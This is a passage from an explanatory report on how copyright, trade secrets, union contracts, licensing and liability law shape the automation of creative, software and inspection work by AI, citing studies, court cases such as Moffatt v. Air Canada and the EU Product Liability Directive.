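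Ownership explains only part of this guidance. The first condition addresses infringement, the next two address confidentiality, and the last addresses performers and unions. Keeping generated material temporary helps with ownership, and it also gives Netflix time to check for other legal problems and consider how audiences will react. Ownership probably mattered little for the collapsing building, since the series as a whole could still have copyright, but it would matter much more for a main character.

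When a producer sells a finished film, buyers also ask for the chain of title, the contracts and registrations that trace each element from its creator to the seller. An employer automatically owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, and a freelancer can sign over the rights. Generated material has no first owner to start the chain. The Copyright Office notes that an AI system cannot produce a work made for hire, because it is not an author and cannot enter into a contract. AI companies often assign their rights in the output to the user, but those rights don't include a copyright, because generated material has none.

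A producer can still sell a film that contains AI-generated elements, but cannot honestly promise exclusive rights to those elements. The buyer may accept this, pay less or ask the producer to have a person redo the elements. Ownership rules can therefore affect who does the work even if nobody ever copies the film.

### What unions, audiences and infringement explain

Copyright's effect on jobs is hardest to isolate for film and television writers, because their union won AI terms at almost the same time. A trial court first ruled against Thaler on August 18, 2023. The Writers Guild of America ended its strike the following month with a contract under which AI cannot be a writer and generated text does not count as "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that determines pay and credit. A studio that gives a writer generated text must disclose its origin and can't use it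 to reduce the writer's pay or credit, for instance by treating the job as a rewrite.

The human authorship requirement lowers the revenue from a generated script, and the contract keeps the studio from saving much on writers. If Congress gave generated scripts full copyright, the contract would still limit the saving. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many series, which protects jobs more directly than copyright does, because a studio can own the copyright in a script written by only one person.

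Copyright explains even less for actors, because a film with a synthetic actor could still have copyright in its script, photography and editing, so ownership alone would give the studio little reason to hire a person. The 2023 contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, requires consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of a performer. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a person must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The writers' 2023 contract ran until May 1, 2026, and the actors' until June 30, 2026, so evidence about these terms mainly concerns the years before those dates.

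Comparing union and non-union productions would help separate the effect of copyright from that of the union contract, because the same copyright rule applies to both but the contract binds only union productions. If non-union companies also kept writers on projects with long-term value and replaced them on disposable ones, ownership would be the better explanation. If they replaced writers on all projects, the contract would be the main reason union productions kept theirs.

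Infringement and ownership are different problems, though they can be confused because company lawyers often handle both. A generated picture may belong to nobody, or it may be so close to an existing picture that someone else has a claim to it. A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette for infringement, alleging that it had used AI to base book covers on his art. A federal judge dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Better filters could reduce the risk of infringement without making the publisher the owner of its covers.

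Audiences can also make AI work less valuable, whatever the law says about ownership. Coca-Cola used generative AI to make Christmas advertisements in 2024, drew heavy criticism from artists and viewers, and did it again in 2025. For that company, at least, the criticism did not outweigh the advantages. Another company might expect a worse reaction and hire people instead, but its reason would be its customers rather than copyright.

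### Work that doesn't need an owner

Companies have the least reason to worry about ownership when they earn nothing from controlling copies, as in the earlier advertisement example. Trademark law protects the brand name and logo in an advertisement even if the picture has no human author. A company may care more about owning a mascot or jingle it plans to use for years.

Much of the value of a social media post or a short news item disappears within days, before a court could do anything about a copy. News also consists largely of facts, which copyright does not protect. A publisher that generates weather reports or match summaries with AI gives up protection only for the wording, which a rival could have rewritten anyway.

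Stock photography is less straightforward. Buyers usually get a nonexclusive license, so a designer who pays for a photograph taken by a person already expects to see it elsewhere. The lack of copyright matters more to the agency that sells the picture, because copyright lets it pursue people who use the picture without paying. Adobe Stock nevertheless accepts generated images from contributors, while Getty Images has refused them since 2022, citing legal concerns. Both agencies operate under US copyright law, so the difference suggests that an agency can accept the lack of copyright if it expects enough sales.

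This fits what Goldberg and Lam found on the online image marketplace. Researchers are therefore unlikely to find jobs that copyright has saved in advertising or stock images. If the rule has an effect, it should appear among people who create scripts, songs and characters that earn money for years.

### Jobs in the industries that rely on copyright

Few studies measure jobs in exactly these industries. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) examines three of them in the United States: film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting and content providers. The researchers, who all work at the Copyright Office, used payroll records from 2018 to 2024 and took the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, as the dividing line.

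Over the next two years, employment fell by 6.0% on average in the copyright industries and rose by 3.9% in all others. Palmedo and colleagues then used a difference-in-differences model, which subtracts the change in the other industries from the change in the copyright industries. They estimated that the average copyright industry in a state had 1,432 fewer workers than if it had followed the trend in the others.

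The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved together. A test for a difference in their earlier trends gave a p-value of 0.089, which is not significant at the usual 5% level but is close enough to leave some doubt. The pandemic had also hit these industries unusually hard, so some of the later gap may reflect an uneven recovery. The 2023 strikes are a less likely explanation, since leaving out New York and California for the two quarters most affected made no material difference. Palmedo and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline.

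In the second part of the study, the researchers examined which workers do well where employers want AI skills. For each metropolitan area, they counted the information-sector job listings in which employers sought those skills and compared the count with employment in the three industries, controlling for earnings, population and total employment. The figures below are the number of additional jobs associated with an increase from two AI listings to three.

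| Group | Before 2023 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma only | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Men | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Women | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ages 22–24 | −3.7 | −4.6 |
| Ages 35–44 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Palmedo and colleagues describe the pattern as more polarized after generative AI arrived, but in these combined figures that is true of age and not of education or gender. The gap between graduates and people with only a high school diploma narrowed from about 4.6 jobs to 3.9, and the gap between men and women narrowed too. Young workers were doing badly where demand for AI skills was high even before most companies had access to generative AI. The listings cover the whole information sector, including telecommunications and data processing, so they are only a rough guide to what a film studio or a publisher wants.

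The study also cannot measure the effect of the human authorship requirement, because the same rule applied to all three industries throughout. But employment in these industries fared worse than in the rest, which makes it harder to argue that the requirement is enough to protect jobs wherever companies depend on copyright. The industries might still have lost more jobs without it. The publishing category also includes software companies, whose programmers face different pressures from novelists or editors.

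Payroll records leave out freelancers, who do much of the creative work. Palmedo and colleagues cite a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that freelance writers and designers lost work and earnings after generative AI appeared. Another study they cite, by Makridis, found no fall in earnings for artists overall, but fewer jobs among those whose work was most exposed to AI. Erickson's case studies of six creative works found people involved at every stage, often in new tasks such as editing AI output, and often without credit.

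### Should the law protect AI output?

Supporters of protection argue that copyright exists to encourage new works and should not depend on how they are made. The AI company BigBear.ai made a version of this argument to the Copyright Office. Opponents answer that AI systems "do not need an incentive to create", as Google told the Office, even though the company might be expected to favor protection.

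That answer is incomplete because the incentive would go to the person who pays for the work, and someone still has to choose the idea, sort through the results and find an audience. Xiyin Tang and other commenters offered a better argument against protection, which is that generated works cost so little that their producers can make money even while others copy them. In the script example, the generated script was profitable even without copyright. Full protection wasn't needed to get a script made, but it would lead the studio to choose AI over the writer.

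The argument fails if a generated work is expensive to make. A company might spend millions refining a generated feature film and lose the money if others could stream it for free the next day. The case for protection is strongest for such projects, although they would probably include enough human writing, selection and editing to earn some copyright under the present rule.

The Authors Guild warned that copyright protection for AI output would encourage companies to fill the market with generated material until human authors could no longer earn a living. The Copyright Office shares this concern and recommends no new protection. It adds that patents, software copyright and trade secrets already reward AI developers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Office that the hope of copyright in outputs drives "very little to no innovation" in generative AI.

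However, withholding copyright cannot by itself keep generated work from flooding the market. The image marketplace filled with generated pictures under the existing rule because sellers could profit without exclusive rights. The policy can discourage companies from building long-lived franchises on generated work, but it does little for an illustrator who competes with cheap generated pictures for jobs where the client will use the image only once.

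Some commenters proposed a separate right for AI output as a compromise, with a shorter term and its own ownership rules, though most who discussed the idea opposed it. Britain's 50-year protection for computer-generated works already resembles this. Such a right would reward investment in expensive generated works, but it would also remove part of the advantage that human writers now have. A very short term, perhaps a few years, would reduce the harm to writers of long-lived works, but it could still cover most of the useful life of an advertisement or a news picture, where protection is least necessary.

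### How easily companies can get around the rule

If a company has a person make a few changes to an AI output, copyright covers only those changes, and the Copyright Office generally won't register a selection of just two or three elements. Light editing may still deter copying, because an outsider can't tell which lines of a finished illustration a person drew, and the disclaimer in the registration need only be a brief, general description. Someone who copies the picture therefore risks taking a protected part by accident. That uncertainty doesn't help an independent illustrator who wants the job.

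It is even simpler for applicants not to disclose that they used AI. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because the picture had made national news. Most applicants' work will never get that kind of publicity, and the Office, which examines about half a million applications a year, relies largely on what applicants tell it. In Yang and Zhang's model, undetected AI use would remove the human creator's advantage.

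The risk that hidden AI use will be discovered grows with the value of the work. A company that sues over a valuable copyright may have to hand over its drafts and emails, and the defendant has good reason to search them for signs of AI. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf*, a 2023 case that the government cites in its brief against Allen, a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. A studio that hid a generated character could lose its registration in the same way years later, after spending heavily on sequels and merchandise.

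A human creator does not face that problem. In *Vedros*, a defendant who had copied a person's work argued that AI could have produced something like it, but the court rejected the defense and ruled for the owner, Reed Smith reports. A studio with records of who wrote and drew its characters can therefore still enforce its rights, even when a competitor could generate something similar. Whether that advantage is worth a writer's salary depends on how long the studio expects to earn money from the work and how likely anyone is to ask where it came from.

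## Software: few legal barriers and fast automation

US copyright law treats computer code much as it treats a film script, and protects only what a person wrote. Yet AI now writes most of the code at several leading companies, so the rule does not discourage automation everywhere.

### How much of the coding AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and engineers had to approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

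Such figures can overstate AI's effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the average for the whole company closer to 50%. Lines of code also measure quantity, not quality. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

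Other companies are some way behind. In a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 90% of developers used coding agents every week and AI generated 47% of the code (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). On GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to it, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the changes proposed in September 2026, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, 2026, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*). A first draft may still need a lot of work, but Amplifying (2026) found a human reviewer for only 45.5% of 268 agent-made changes that significant projects had accepted.

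METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do rather than how much companies use them. It gives models tasks that people have also done and estimates the task length, measured in skilled-human time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now reaches up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and doubles about every 3.6 months.

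The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. For 27 hours, that gives a range of roughly 12 to 62 hours. Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found that the projected lengths were 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate.

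Programmers write more code with AI coding agents, but this has not yet produced much more software or clearly reduced employment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it late or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Total employment did not change significantly either, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone is less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

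That result is compatible with the drop in employment among young developers that *The Institutional Window* cites, because a firm can hire fewer beginners without shrinking. A comparison between firms also misses any change that affects all of them. Many of the agents in the data were much weaker than those on sale by late 2026.

### Why companies can do without copyright in code

Many software companies sell access to a program instead of copies of it. The program runs on the company's own servers, so customers see the screens and results but never the code. Trade secret law protects that code whether a person or an AI wrote it, if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Such steps include having employees sign confidentiality agreements and having customers accept terms that forbid reverse engineering.

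Copyright in code was also never very strong. It protects how a program is written, not what it does, so a competitor could always study a product and write its own version. Losing the copyright in billing software therefore costs a company far less than a studio would lose without the copyright in a character.

Suppose a program costs as much to write as the script in the earlier invented example, but secrecy and subscriptions let the AI version bring in 170 instead of 60. Its profit is then 165, about twice the human version's 80, so using AI becomes the more profitable choice.

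Updating software quickly also protects companies against code theft. Someone who steals a service's code gets one version, without the servers, data, customers or the people who know how to run it. If the company rewrites large parts of the program every few months, the stolen copy is soon out of date.

Secrecy doesn't protect code in some situations where copyright would. A company can sue an employee who leaks its code, but a stranger who downloads the code with no reason to think it was stolen may be free to use it. Copyright would bind the stranger too. Software that runs on the customer's device, such as a game or a phone app, is also harder to keep secret, because a skilled user can extract much of the code.

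Coding tools can weaken secrecy. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) describes terms that let the company train models on the prompts, surrounding code and suggestions of people with individual plans for its AI tool, Copilot, unless they opt out. GitHub claims no ownership of this data and says it will not share it with outside AI developers for their own training. Still, a business whose staff paste its code into personal accounts could find it harder to convince a court that it took reasonable steps to keep the code secret.

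### Where ownership still matters

Open-source software depends on copyright more than most commercial software does. Its developers publish the code and let anyone use it under a license. Copyleft licenses, such as the GPL and the milder LGPL, require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Developers can enforce this requirement only because copying the code without permission would infringe their copyright. If AI wrote the code and nobody owns the copyright, developers can't enforce the license.

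Permissive licenses, such as the MIT license, require little more than a copyright notice and a warranty disclaimer, so developers who release code under them lose much less than copyleft developers do. A copyleft project therefore has a reason to keep human programmers that does not apply to a company selling access to its software.

A dispute in March 2026 raised the question of how AI affects licenses on code that people wrote. It concerned chardet, a free library that detects which character set a text uses and that much Python software relies on (Meeker, *The Chardet Controversy*). Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet and released it under the LGPL in 2006. A later maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had wanted a more permissive license for years, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Blanchard had Claude rewrite the whole program and released the result as version 7.0.0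 under the MIT license.

Pilgrim objected that this violated the LGPL, and Corbet (2026) sets out the arguments in *The relicensing of chardet*. Programmers who want to copy what a program does without copying its code sometimes use a "clean room", in which the people writing the new version have never seen the old code. Pilgrim pointed out that the maintainers knew the old code well, and said that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent work. He said that he had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and that a comparison tool had found almost no similarity between the versions.

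Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Claude looked at the old source at one point, and its training data almost certainly included earlier versions. But seeing a program is not the same as copying it, and Pilgrim would have to identify protected expression that survived in the new release. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, who saw no basis for concluding that the new release had to use that license. A low similarity score doesn't prove Blanchard's case either. Corbet notes that a translation into another programming language would also score low, and most people would still call it derived from the original.

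The new version may have no copyright owner, whether or not it infringes the old one. Blanchard designed, reviewed and tested it but did not write the code by hand. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning about prompts, directing Claude this way may not make him the author of the code. The lack of an author would matter little under the MIT license, but it could make a copyleft license on the same code unenforceable.

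Corbet expected the new license to stand, because a lawsuit would be expensive and uncertain. If it does, the dispute weakens the case for human programmers. Copyleft used to work partly because rewriting a library took months. Once AI can rewrite one quickly and cheaply, owning the original is worth less, and there is less reason to pay a person to write code in order to own it. Keeping source code secret becomes relatively more valuable, because an AI can't paraphrase code it has never seen.

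Ownership also matters when a company is sold, because buyers commonly scan the code for open-source licenses and ask the seller to promise that it owns what it is selling. A seller whose code came mostly from AI has the same problem as a producer selling a film with generated elements. It can offer to cover specific losses, which may satisfy buyers who mainly want the customers, data and staff. Ownership concerns did not deter investors in Anthropic, which had a "blockbuster IPO" in 2026 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though they were buying its models and revenue far more than the text of its code.

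### Infringement claims and who pays for them

A company that doesn't need to own its code still has to worry that someone else owns it. Coding models are trained on public code, including copyleft code, and occasionally reproduce a passage closely. The passage's owner could then sue the company that used it or insist that the company follow the license. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in 2022. By mid-2024 a federal judge had dismissed most of the claims, but a lawyer advising a cautious company would still have seen some risk.

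Vendors took over much of this risk by offering indemnities. An indemnity lowers *s* in the profit calculation, the deployer's share of a loss. The protection for Copilot comes with conditions:

- The customer's main agreement must already provide for a defense against outside claims. The clause, which ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot* recorded in September 2026, extends that defense to Copilot's suggestions but does not create one. Terms.Law's *Can a Copilot suggestion put GPL code into my proprietary project?* describes such a defense as a feature of plans for organizations.
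- The customer must set the duplicate detection filter to "Block", according to Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*. The filter stops suggestions that closely match public code.
- Business customers have had the same protection for preview features since July 2025, without the usual liability cap. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) says that the change does not affect individual users.

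Microsoft acknowledges that the filter does not apply to every part of Copilot. According to the wording ConductAtlas recorded, the customer also keeps "all responsibility" for its code, including the suggestions it uses. An indemnity pays for a copyright dispute but does not fix a bug or remove copyleft code from a finished product.

Anthropic's indemnity for business customers covers Claude's output and its training data if the customer followed the terms, according to ConductAtlas. When the company introduced this protection in January 2024, it excluded claims arising from the customer's prompts, misuse or changes to the output, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*. Blockchain News' *Anthropic's updated terms of service* also lists exclusions for combinations with other companies' technology and for some patent and trademark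 claims. Programmers routinely edit AI code and combine it with other code, so a broad reading of these exclusions would leave little protection. Such exclusions usually apply only where the change or combination gave rise to the claim, which leaves more of the protection intact.

A large company can therefore use AI-generated code with little fear of a copyright suit, while a freelancer on an individual plan may bear the whole risk. If the risk of infringement were a serious obstacle, freelancers would use AI coding tools noticeably less than employees of large companies who do similar work.

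### Why bugs cost the seller little

Most software contracts disclaim any promise that the program will work without errors. They also exclude indirect losses, such as a customer's lost sales, and cap the seller's liability for other losses, often at the fees paid over the previous year. If a customer pays $12,000 a year for payroll software and a bug costs it $300,000, the seller may owe at most $12,000.

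The customer can't easily avoid the cap by suing for negligence. Under the US economic loss rule, a buyer who suffers only financial harm from a defective product generally has to rely on the contract. People outside the contract usually can't recover purely financial losses either. The rule does not protect a seller whose software injures someone or damages other property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, covered in the next section, makes such claims easier in Europe.

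In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which liability caps often do not cover.

These rules apply equally to human and AI code, but they favor AI indirectly by reducing the penalty for using a less reliable author. If AI doubled the number of bugs in a payroll program, the expected payout might double too, but from a very low base. The bugs would hurt the seller mainly through angry customers and repair work, both of which decrease as AI improves.

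Licensing law creates almost no barrier to automating software work. US states license professional engineers, but most programmers never need that license. The national council of engineering licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

### Law or the nature of code?

The rival explanation is that AI is better suited to coding than to most other work. Models have plenty of public code to learn from. Running code exposes errors quickly and lets AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which software tests each attempt and rewards the successful ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had clearly accelerated on several measures, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

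METR's results allow a rough comparison of the two explanations, because the law restricts none of its tasks but only some have automatic checks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Low legal barriers are therefore not enough to produce fast automation.

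Fast automation doesn't strictly require easy checking by machine either. AI-generated pictures filled an online image marketplace even though no program can reliably test whether a picture is good. But buyers can judge a picture at a glance, so checking still took little effort.

The bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found in code review also has little to do with the law. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. No statute requires those reviews for most ordinary software. Firms do them because faulty code is expensive to repair and drives customers away. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it already uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught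 about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

The claim that law matters more than capability fails for ordinary software. Giving AI code full copyright would change little for a company that keeps its code secret, and better models moved most of Anthropic's coding to AI in about 15 months while the copyright rule stayed the same. But law may still affect how fast companies automate. If programmers had needed a license, or sellers had owed full compensation for every bug, companies might have adopted the same models much more slowly.

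### Software that regulators certify

Aircraft and medical device software is a better test of the law's effect, because this code can also be run and checked but faces much greater legal demands. Aircraft makers generally follow the DO-178C standard, which the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts as a way of meeting its safety rules. It sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, developers must trace each requirement to the code and the tests, show that the tests exercise every condition in the program's decisions, and have someone other than the author verify much of the work. Medical device makers use another standard, IEC 62304, which also demands more evidence where a failure could cause serious injury.

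Neither standard requires a human to write the code. An AI could draft flight software if the developers then verified it in full. To replace part of that verification with a tool, they would have to show that the tool was dependable enough, which is difficult for a model whose answers vary between runs. The effect resembles that of the required review in the scan example. If writing the code made up 20% of a project's cost and verification most of the rest, free AI coding could save at most 20%.

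If code suits AI because it is easy to test, AI should draft about the same share of certified code as of ordinary code, and projects should get stuck at verification. If legal demands discourage companies from using AI at all, AI should also draft a much smaller share of certified code. The figures from GitHub, Google and Anthropic don't show which explanation is right, because they don't separate certified code from the rest. One hint comes from the car industry, where safety-related software follows a similar standard. GitHub quotes a manager at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, praising Copilot as the quickest and safest way to give its developers AI. But this is a customer's endorsement on a vendor's website, and it doesn't show whether CARIAD's developers use Copilot for brake software or only for the entertainment screen.

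Even if AI wrote far less flight software than web software, that would not prove that the law caused the gap. Aircraft makers keep their code private, so models have trained on less of it, and some of it runs only on special hardware. The makers would also test carefully without a regulator, because crashes kill people. A fairer comparison would be between two programs from the same company at different DO-178C levels, or between two heart-rate apps that read the same sensor. An app that only tracks fitness generally needs no approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, while one that claims to detect an irregular heartbeat usually needs it. If the same team let AI write most of the first app but little of the second, regulation would be a much more likely reason than the nature of the code.

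## Who pays when AI makes a mistake, and who will insure it

Software makers pay little for bugs in ordinary business software, because most of the losses are financial and contracts cap liability for them. A company takes a bigger risk when AI does work that could injure someone, or when the AI misleads customers who never agreed to a cap.

In a hypothetical case, a home-inspection company uses AI to examine photographs of a house's wiring. The AI misses a dangerous connection, an inspector who works for the company signs the report, and the buyer moves in. A year later the wiring starts a fire that injures the buyer and burns part of the house, at a total cost of $400,000.

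### What the buyer has to prove

The buyer would sue the inspector for negligence, and would have to show that a competent inspector would have noticed the connection and that a warning would have led to a repair before the fire. The claim fails if most inspectors would also have missed the connection, but it is much stronger if the inspector signed without looking at the photographs.

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the buyer can also collect from the company if the inspector was careless. No such rule covers a mistake by the AI, which is neither an employee nor a legal person. If the company had sent out the AI's report without an inspector, the buyer would have to prove that the company itself was careless, perhaps because it never tested the AI on old houses. Full automation can therefore make the victim's case harder to prove. *Blaming the Machine,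 Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that holding companies liable for AI agents as they are for employees might discourage them from replacing staff.

The claim against the developer is usually the hardest. To prove negligence, the buyer must show what a careful developer would have done differently, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Under strict product liability, the buyer would have to prove a defect instead, but Nguyen and colleagues note that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products. Courts can still apply their ordinary product liability rules. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the question.

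### Air Canada's chatbot

In a small-claims case, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its website chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days, but linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,630 and applied on time, but the airline refused to pay.

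In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on the information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

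The ruling does not make companies liable for every chatbot error, and as a small-claims decision it does not bind other courts. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. It also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not decide whether a disclaimer would have protected it.

Awards of this size would rarely make a chatbot unprofitable. If the chatbot saved an airline C$5 a conversation, the awards would exceed the savings only if more than about one conversation in 160 ended like Moffatt's. Few customers would spend months pursuing C$650, so the airline would probably pay for only a fraction of the chatbot's mistakes.

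### How fault turns into money

Suppose a jury in the wiring case puts 60% of the fault on the inspection company, 30% on the developer and 10% on the buyer, who ignored a burning smell. How much the buyer can collect depends on the state's rule on shared fault and on which defendants can pay.

| Rule | Both defendants can pay | The inspection company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $360,000 | $120,000 |
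| The buyer may collect everything from either defendant (joint and several liability) | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Any fault by the buyer bars the claim (contributory negligence) | $0 | $0 |

Contracts can then shift the loss. Home inspectors often cap their liability at the inspection fee, although some states won't enforce such a cap. The cap also wouldn't bind a guest hurt in the fire. The developer's standard terms might also require the inspection company to reimburse the developer for the $120,000 it paid. The company would then owe the full $360,000, even though the jury blamed it for only 60% of the loss. A hospital chain or a bank might negotiate better terms, but a small inspection company probably couldn't.

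### Why the nearest person may take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

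In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case fits Elish's argument about blame, but Uber still paid compensation, settling with members of the victim's family within weeks of the death.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide fault when AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each two of four short cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be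 at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case. When they had to reassign that fault, they did not give all of it to the deployer in 71 of 97 answers, or 73%. That figure overstates the effect because it counts answers that kept the other parties' blame in the same proportions. For example, one participant gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Dividing the AI's share in proportion would give the victim 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%, which raises the victim's and user's shares but not their blame relative to the deployer. Participants gave the victim or user more than a proportional share in only 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. The extra blame went to the user alone in 13 of these, the victim alone in 10 and both in three.

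This modestly supports Elish, since the user is the person nearest to the AI. But the researchers wrote two of the cases so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm, which makes it reasonable to blame the user instead. No comparison group divided the fault twice without the instruction about AI, so some of the changes may have come from participants reconsidering their first answers. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss the case.

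In the last stage, the researchers explained how fault affects payment and provided a calculator that showed the amounts. Some participants learned all-or-nothing rules like those in the table. They could have adjusted their findings to help the victim collect, but only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned gradual rules. None of the four rules tested had a statistically significant effect on its own, though together they raised findings favorable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. Joint liability would not help a victim whom the jurors blamed.

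### Europe's new rule for defective software

In the European Union, the buyer may not need to prove that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It applies to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026.

The buyer still has to prove a defect, a loss and a link between them. Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts also consider whether it failed to do so, as when inspection software overlooks a fire hazard. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove but the buyer shows that one is likely, the court must presume a defect unless the developer proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if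 the developer withholds evidence it was required to disclose.

The developer can't limit its liability to the buyer by contract, and it doesn't pay less if the inspector was also careless. It can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defense. A business that sells AI under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents. Noncommercial open-source software is exempt.

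The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial harm. If the buyer had found the bad wiring in time and paid €10,000 to replace it, the directive would not have covered that cost, nor would it have covered Moffatt's fare. Businesses cannot use it to claim for their own losses.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. It covered fault-based claims, including those against companies that only use AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused the harm and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission saw "no foreseeable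 agreement" among member states. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green lawmakers called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while a leading center-right member said the existing AI Act was enough.

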